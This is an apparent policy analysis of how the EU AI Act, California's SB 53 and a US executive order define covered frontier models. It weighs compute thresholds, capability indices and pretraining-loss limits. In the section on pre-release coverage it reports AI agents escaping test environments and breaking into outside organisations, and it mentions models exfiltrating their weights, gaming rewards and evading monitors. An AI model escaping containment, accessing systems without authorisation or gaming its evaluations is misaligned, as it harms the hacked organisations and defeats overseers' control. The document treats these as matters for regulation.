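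The Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. For smaller changes, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider. The guidelines shift responsibility for large modifications because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones. For a developer that lets anyone download its model, this would include the effects of strangers removing its safeguards.

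### The hazards named in the same law

Other parts of the AI Act apply no matter how simple or advanced the system is. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images.

According to INNOQ's *Article Browser*, the Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an EU conformity assessment, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A company can assess for itself that its system poses no significant risk despite a listed use. As in Colorado, the classification depends on the use. A systemic-risk model inside a hiring product could come under the systemic-risk rules for the model and the high-risk rules for the product.

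For the most capable models, the clearest list of hazards is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
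- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The EU's scheme is thus a hybrid like California's, though the two lists of hazards differ. The code's cyber risk includes help for human hackers, which California's definition of catastrophic risk may leave out. The code also covers manipulation, which California's definition omits, probably because the harm is hard to measure in deaths or property damage. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show by other means how it complies and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information and access.

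These hazards don't affect which models enter the category. If a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations poses one of the four risks, its provider doesn't have to assess that risk unless the Commission designates the model or the model otherwise has high-impact capabilities.

### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The first major dispute over the Act's reach was about internal testing, not compute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying reporting by Euronews, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).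 Because the developers were testing the models internally, lawyers asked whether the Act applied at all.

The argument that it did not apply rests on the Act's definitions. Zhang Ying's Huxiu commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) combines three of them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Together they seem to leave out a model that exists only inside a laboratory, however dangerous it is. Zhang considers this a structural gap that arose because the legislators had finished products in mind. Article 2 of the Act supports this reading, since it separately excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

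By contrast, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes and maintains the code of a chatbot sold in Europe could meet that description. A model undergoing a hacking test fits it less well, because no customer's service depends on the test.

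The rules on timing are another argument that the Act applies before release. Otherwise, it would make little sense to require notification before training ends, or to count a model's life from pretraining. The argument works well for a model that later goes on sale. Under the guidelines, it is the same model throughout, so the Commission could at least ask whether its provider took account of what happened in testing. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never intended to release, because nothing then makes the company that model's provider.

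Article 2's exclusion for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. Although the hacked organisations were real, a court might reasonably decide that a model's accidental escape from a simulation is not such a test, because nobody planned a trial in the real world. Companies with poor containment would then get a broader exemption than those that openly plan to test outside the laboratory.

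A laboratory that already sells other models in the EU has duties for those models in any case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as incidents that a provider must report, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company. That duty applies only if the Act covers the model.

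California's law avoids most of this difficulty because it applies to a company once the company starts training a frontier model, even if the model never reaches a customer.

Accounts differ on when the Commission began requesting information from AI companies. Huxiu reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed on 29 August that requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Stanciuc says the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so there may have been two rounds. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's AI Office sent its questions about the summer's incidents after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

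Stanciuc reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it fines either company over a model that was still in testing, the dispute could reach the Court of Justice of the EU, the only body that can interpret the Act authoritatively.

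## Checking whether a compute line catches the right models

A drafter can test a compute threshold for over-inclusion and under-inclusion by comparing two lists: the models above the threshold and the models the law is meant to reach. In the earlier illustration of a year with 1,000 releases, seven of them dangerous, the comparison looks like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
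| Above the threshold | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 978 | 980 |

Three quarters of the models above the threshold are harmless, and the threshold misses two of the seven dangerous models (29%). These two error rates should be reported separately, because overall accuracy is misleading when dangerous models are rare. The threshold classifies 983 of the 1,000 models correctly, but a rule that covered no models would classify 993 correctly.

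In practice, the second row is hard to fill in, because if a law requires tests only above the threshold, the dangerous models below it go undetected until one causes harm. Testing a random sample wouldn't help much, since a regulator who tested 50 of the 980 models would have about a 90% chance of missing both dangerous ones. The regulator would do better to test the models with the highest general scores, along with any trained on unusual data such as genomes.

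A law can also fail to cover a harm for reasons other than its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of that summer, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this a mistake. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that does less harm falls outside the definition even if the model used 10^27 operations, so a lower compute threshold would not help. After the hack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

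### How many models will be above the thresholds

The most detailed forecasts concern the first list, the models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from how much computation the world will use for AI. Historical data suggested that this total was growing 6.3-fold a year, and another researcher's analysis suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces a rate of about 4.1-fold. They then assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.

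The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 the largest model in the data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5×10^25 operations, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of all training compute. Apart from Gemini Ultra, the models in that range used about 7.2×10^25 operations, enough for one more model of the same size or for 14 at the bottom of the range, so the 90% share doesn't determine how many models there were. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of the total goes to the largest model. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scales, which spreads the compute over more models.

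| Threshold | Models by April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They also expect the number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year, which would not happen with a threshold tied to the largest training run.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared a month later and starts from investment. It calculates the size of the largest training run from estimates of how much companies will spend on the largest computing cluster, how much computation each dollar buys and how long training lasts. It then uses historical patterns to estimate how many smaller models will accompany that run. The median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the count grew at a constant percentage rate between those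 dates, it would be about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

In a conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, Epoch AI projects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, where the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion and many more developers compete near the frontier, it projects 528. A regulator that hired enough staff for the conservative scenario could face almost nine times as many models as it planned for.

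### What the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it has more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million, state-of-the-art performance or clear historical importance. Many ordinary models meet none of these criteria. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable.

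The database is more complete near the frontier because the largest models usually attract attention, so the undercount gets worse as a fixed threshold falls further behind them. Kumar and Manning say this selection effect pushes their median estimates towards a lower bound. The undercount probably hides over-inclusion in particular, since a model that sets no records and that few people use or cite is more likely to be harmless than a famous one. But it could also hide a specialised model that is dangerous because of its unusual training data.

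The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models. The databases omit models that companies keep secret, and many developers don't publish their training compute. In 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models.

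The forecasts also do not show how many models a particular law would cover. Kumar and Manning note that some models will be available only outside the EU or the US, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Companies may also avoid releasing models that would bring them under a rule. But a law may cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecasts do not count these.

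In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 and that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The forecasts support the direction of his claim, since in the median case the number of models above 10^25 rises more than fivefold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, to 165. But 165 models would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley, especially as the large developers each train several.

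On 30 November, Sacks said that leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If so, a threshold of 10^25 would cover many models well behind the frontier. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that several of its leading models had used less than a tenth of that amount.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

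Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

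Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Forecasts built on a database that uses such estimates may therefore count models that never crossed the threshold. The database also omits non-notable models, which biases the count downward, and nobody outside the companies can say which error is larger.

Anthropic did not say which models were below the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that they include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He had earlier guessed 3×10^26 operations, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, for the Opus 4 models, so this is a substantial revision. Nesov follows the subject closely, and a regulator relying on outside estimates could easily have made the same mistake.

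If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models but misses several that were among the best available when they came out. Kaplan's disclosure is enough to show that the threshold covers too few models if the law is meant to cover any model that advances the frontier. If the law is meant to cover models that can help with a biological weapon, somebody would have to test each model for that ability before counting it as a miss.

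### What this means for laws that start at 10^26

California's SB 53 covers a developer that has one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the developer's duties don't apply to its smaller models. If the developer trains one model with 3×10^26 operations and five with 8×10^25, the law doesn't require release reports or incident reports for those five.

Even the company-level coverage depends on a leading developer making at least one very large training run. The biggest companies probably do for now, but a well-funded newcomer could use the same efficient methods and never cross the compute line.

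California legislators created the gap deliberately when they removed foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they would need a new statute to respond to evidence like Kaplan's.

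California may come to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators would still have to define "AI company".

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is less prone to this kind of error, although Kaplan's phrase "considerably less" is too vague to show how many Claude models are also below 10^25.

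International agreements that monitor large computing clusters have a more serious problem. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would let developers publish advances in training methods because governments would be watching every cluster large enough for developers to exploit them. If frontier ability takes less compute than the planners assumed, a developer could reach it on an unmonitored cluster. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot.

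### Falling compute costs

Developers now need less compute to reach a given level of ability because they have found better training methods, model designs and data. Kaplan wrote that this progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which means a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

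Patel and Han measured part of this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical public training recipe and a public dataset. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

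The experiment's models used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the US threshold, and the experiment covers only pretraining with public methods. Larger models may have gained more, because some improvements work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25.

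It is simple to calculate how long a threshold lasts at a given rate. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold in

ln 10 ÷ ln r years.

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026. The threefold rate is an assumption between the two estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Date when the ability takes 10^25 |
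|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | Summer 2030 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | January 2029 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | March 2028 |

At the sixfold rate, something that took 10^26 operations when Grok 3 appeared in February 2025 would have taken 10^25 by about June 2026. By the earlier price estimates, renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million in late 2026, which many start-ups can afford.

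The real dates could be later if new methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson's example suggests, because a rate measured at 10^26 would then overstate efficiency gains for a developer at 10^25. They could also be earlier, because progress may have accelerated since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI base models predicted the company's own unseen code. The models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. More compute could explain some of this improvement, so these figures don't directly measure efficiency gains.

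Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 with 3×10^26 operations, and that methods developed later in 2026 will make training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would then take about 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26, so a developer could match Fable 5.0 and stay just outside the definition.

### Reasoning training

Training compute is also a poor guide to ability because some operations improve a model much more than others. The clearest example is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through a problem at length. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Scores on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 95%.

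Epoch AI thinks o1's additional training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of o1's improvement came from letting it think for longer when it answered, rather than from the training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

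A threshold based on total compute can easily miss such a change. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 operations for pretraining and another 9×10^24 for reasoning training. The total is 9.9×10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. Another developer could spend 1.1×10^26 on pretraining alone and exceed the threshold, even though its model would probably be much worse at science and mathematics.

Anthropic's data show a similar mismatch between pretraining and ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137.

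The effect is also visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began to concentrate on reasoning models.

The compute used for reasoning training won't necessarily stay small. Epoch AI estimated that it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If it starts at a tenth of the pretraining total, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. More models would then cross the legal thresholds because of their reasoning training, which both California and the EU count. But the total would still count all operations as equally useful, and nobody has a reliable way to weight them.

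### Tools and longer thinking

A model can also become more capable after training ends, when developers connect it to a web browser, a code editor or other software and let it take many steps to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and tools. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same.

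Models can also use more compute on each problem. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving beyond the amount of compute they used per task in training from newer ones that keep improving far past it. With the newer kind, a customer who pays for a very long attempt may get results the developer never saw in training. Tillman thinks this makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder, because testers may stop before the model reaches its best performance.

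Adding the compute a model uses during a task to its training total would not solve the problem, because it would hardly ever move a model across a threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 operations to produce one token. If it writes ten million tokens while working on a single task, it uses 2×10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of 10^26. That much thinking could still make the difference between failing and succeeding at the task. To take account of it, a law would have to require tests with generous time and tools.

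### What remains of the case for compute

Epoch AI explains most of these problems but still sees good reasons to use compute. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. Epoch AI also expects new abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. Like Heim and Koessler, it sees a threshold as a way to select models for closer examination, not to rank them by danger.

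The argument about timing is as good as it was in 2024, but the argument that compute figures can be compared has held up less well. Nesov has to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit operations to interpret Anthropic's figures, and outsiders overestimated compute totals for years without being able to check them.

Compute also still identifies most of the biggest efforts. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and if Nesov's guesses are correct, Anthropic's largest models are above 10^26. The largest models remain a sensible place to look first for new dangers. But it is no longer safe to assume that a model below 10^26 is well behind the frontier. By the end of 2026, a regulator who looked only above that line would have missed some of the models moving the frontier.

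The US threshold misses most of the models that one leading developer released in a year. Saying that the threshold is only a filter answers Sacks's complaint about harmless models above the line, but it doesn't excuse missing these models.

This is stronger evidence against the number 10^26 than against using compute at all. A threshold of 10^25 would cover about 84 more models by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. Testing them all would cost about $17 million at the $200,000 per evaluation assumed earlier, which is small compared with the cost of training them. Some of the extra paperwork would fall on smaller companies, as Sacks warns. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring only notification and testing for models between 10^25 and 10^26, and keeping the heavier duties for larger models or for those that fail a test.

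Lowering the threshold would not be a permanent solution. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Epoch AI doubts that even regular changes would be enough, because developers keep improving models in ways the compute total doesn't measure.

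## Using a test score as the line

A law or company policy can apply its duties to models that score above a set level on a test. A good test detects an ability whether the developer got it from more compute, better data, distillation or reasoning training. But the score depends heavily on how the test is run, so a drafter has to specify the testing procedure as well as the benchmark and the threshold.

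### What the rule has to specify

Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 50% on a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the rule covers a particular model.

Two test results for the same model might differ partly by chance. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model that can solve half of such tasks will usually score between 40% and 60%. With 400 tasks, the range is 45% to 55%. A rule that sets the line at 50% therefore has to specify how many tasks the test contains and what happens to a model that scores 47%.

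The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves each task one time in ten scores about 10% with a single attempt per task, and about 88% with 20 attempts if the tester counts any success. Hackers can usually tell when an attack has worked and can keep trying, so the second figure better measures the danger. For an amateur mixing a nerve agent, a single attempt may be more realistic, because a mistake could be fatal.

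The test's tasks have to resemble the harm. Puzzles from hacking contests have a known solution, whereas a hospital's network may have no exploitable flaw, or several that work only in combination. The rule should also allow the tools, time and computing budget that a serious attacker would have. It has to specify whether the tester first removes the model's safeguards, and how hard the tester must try to bring out the model's full ability. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it can involve rewriting the instructions many times or giving the model extra training on similar tasks.

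The rule must specify who runs the test. The developer knows the model best but usually has a reason to want a low score. A government agency or outside company has less reason to want one but may lack the skills or access to test the model properly.

A usable definition might cover a model if an accredited tester cannot rule out a true score of 50% or more on a stated version of the benchmark, with safeguards off, a listed set of tools and 20 attempts per task. This wording is much longer than "more than 10^26 operations", and someone would have to update the list of tools. The 2024 draft of SB 1047 specified none of these details because its performance clause referred only to general benchmarks.

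### Capability indices

Any single general benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and developers may train their models to score well on it. A composite index reduces both problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts benchmark results on a single scale for comparing models over time.

Averaging the percentages would not work, because 60% on an easy exam means less than 60% on a hard one, and few models have taken every test. The method that Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and steepness a for each benchmark, so that they best fit all the known scores:

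expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. Models at 180 and 190 should score 98% and 99%, so this benchmark can hardly distinguish them. The index can still distinguish them if it includes harder benchmarks.

An index score is an estimate with a margin of error. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. If a law set its threshold at 155, the best estimate would leave the model out, but part of the range would be above the threshold. The law has to specify which figure counts, as it does with compute estimates, which also have a margin of error.

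A model's score can also change after its release, because the method estimates all the scores together and adding a new benchmark can slightly raise or lower old ones. A law could therefore begin to cover an existing model because Epoch AI added a mathematics exam to the index. A statute could avoid this by specifying a fixed version of the index, but that version would gradually become less useful for comparing the newest models.

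A general index can also miss specialized models. Model D, the hypothetical small hacking assistant, might score low because it is bad at chemistry, law and translation.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a general measure that doesn't use exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared metric for safety standards. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins. For each token, the tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

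loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point its models began solving open mathematics problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

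Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, which is a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

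The limit could take effect soon. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, compared with nearly three years at the rate from 2022 to 2025.

Loss has some advantages over compute and ordinary benchmarks. It improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method, while a compute total doesn't reflect that improvement. It also tends to fall smoothly as training grows, so developers can forecast it from smaller runs and a limit can apply before the large run ends. Lorica notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing development but considers it much better than compute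 alone.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own loss curve and a reply. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below for OpenAI's models, which oaoage collected from his post, use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

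| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, the three Claude Sonnet models discussed earlier had nearly equal losses but index scores from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. A loss limit just beyond GPT-4's would not have slowed any of the first generation of reasoning models.

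*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A drafter therefore has good reason to cover a model with a very low loss, but not to exempt one because its loss is higher. A definition that covers any model meeting either a loss threshold or another test would work better than one that uses loss alone.

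Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation, which can change the figure without a corresponding change in what the model can do. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so training on more code in a similar style would probably lower that loss without improving the model as much in general.

His third objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, so the model may learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended. A company could stay within the limit by using a weaker pretrained model and doing much more reinforcement learning on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic's post also warns that companies could spend the intervening time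 finding better ways to train models.

These are strong objections to a rule based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposed limits would also include "other measurements", but the passage that sets out the proposal does not name them.

### Comparing loss between companies

A common limit also needs a common scale, which doesn't exist yet. Kaplan says each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

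Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, and each model's −ln(p) values add up to 900 over the whole file. If the first company's model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,250, their losses are 0.90 and 0.72. If companies had to stop once their loss fell below 0.75, only the second would have to stop. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

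It's harder to agree on which text to use. If regulators published a standard test file, copies would end up in training data and every company's loss would fall. If they kept the file secret, someone outside the companies would have to run it on unreleased models. The file would also have to be large. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out data are limited. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the recent acceleration in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

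The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposal, in Pachocki's essay, also provides for no outside checks, so a company under commercial pressure would grade itself on a private test. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the tests.

Kaplan proposes replacing a single loss limit with three measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index is an intrinsic test, while the other two concern particular dangers. These measures would cover o3 properly, and companies would gain less by moving effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan also proposes that companies share their loss data.

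The three measures would also be harder to administer, because each needs its own threshold and procedure. There is no agreed way to calculate how much AI speeds up research. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary. A regulator could start with the capability index, which already exists, and add the other two as researchers learn to measure them.

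### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026), bases the category of "covered frontier model" on a classified test of one hazard, advanced cyber capabilities, not on compute, size or revenue.

The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create the test and set the threshold. It then states that the Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both.

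Designation creates no mandatory duties under the order. The voluntary 30-day access period comes before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also provides for hospitals, banks and utilities to get access to covered models to defend their systems. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an earlier version, which Trump declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days of access, and sees no other substantive difference. The firm also asks whether the government might use its review to extract concessions from developers anyway.

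Of the hypothetical models from earlier sections, the test would probably cover D, the small hacking assistant that the compute thresholds miss. It would not cover B, the virus model, or C, the chatbot that can help someone make a nerve agent, unless they could also hack. A hazard-specific definition usually covers dangerous models of any size, but only if they pose the hazard it names.

### The unpublished framework

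The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI framework was complete but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued at the beginning of September. Allen (2026) explains the suit for the organisation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Its complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's (2026) *Left-right coalition seeks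 release of White House AI framework*.

In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and its legal authority. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps confidential, and privileged internal discussions. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified, unless the government has since classified it or is relying on a few classified passages. The government also says it cannot usefully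 separate any part for release.

Months after the framework was finished, the public did not know which models it covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the questions left unanswered by the lack of publication.

### One official as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as having the Director of the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. It objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch mistakes. If the test contained a broken task, or the tester used a tool incorrectly, the office would have to notice its own error.

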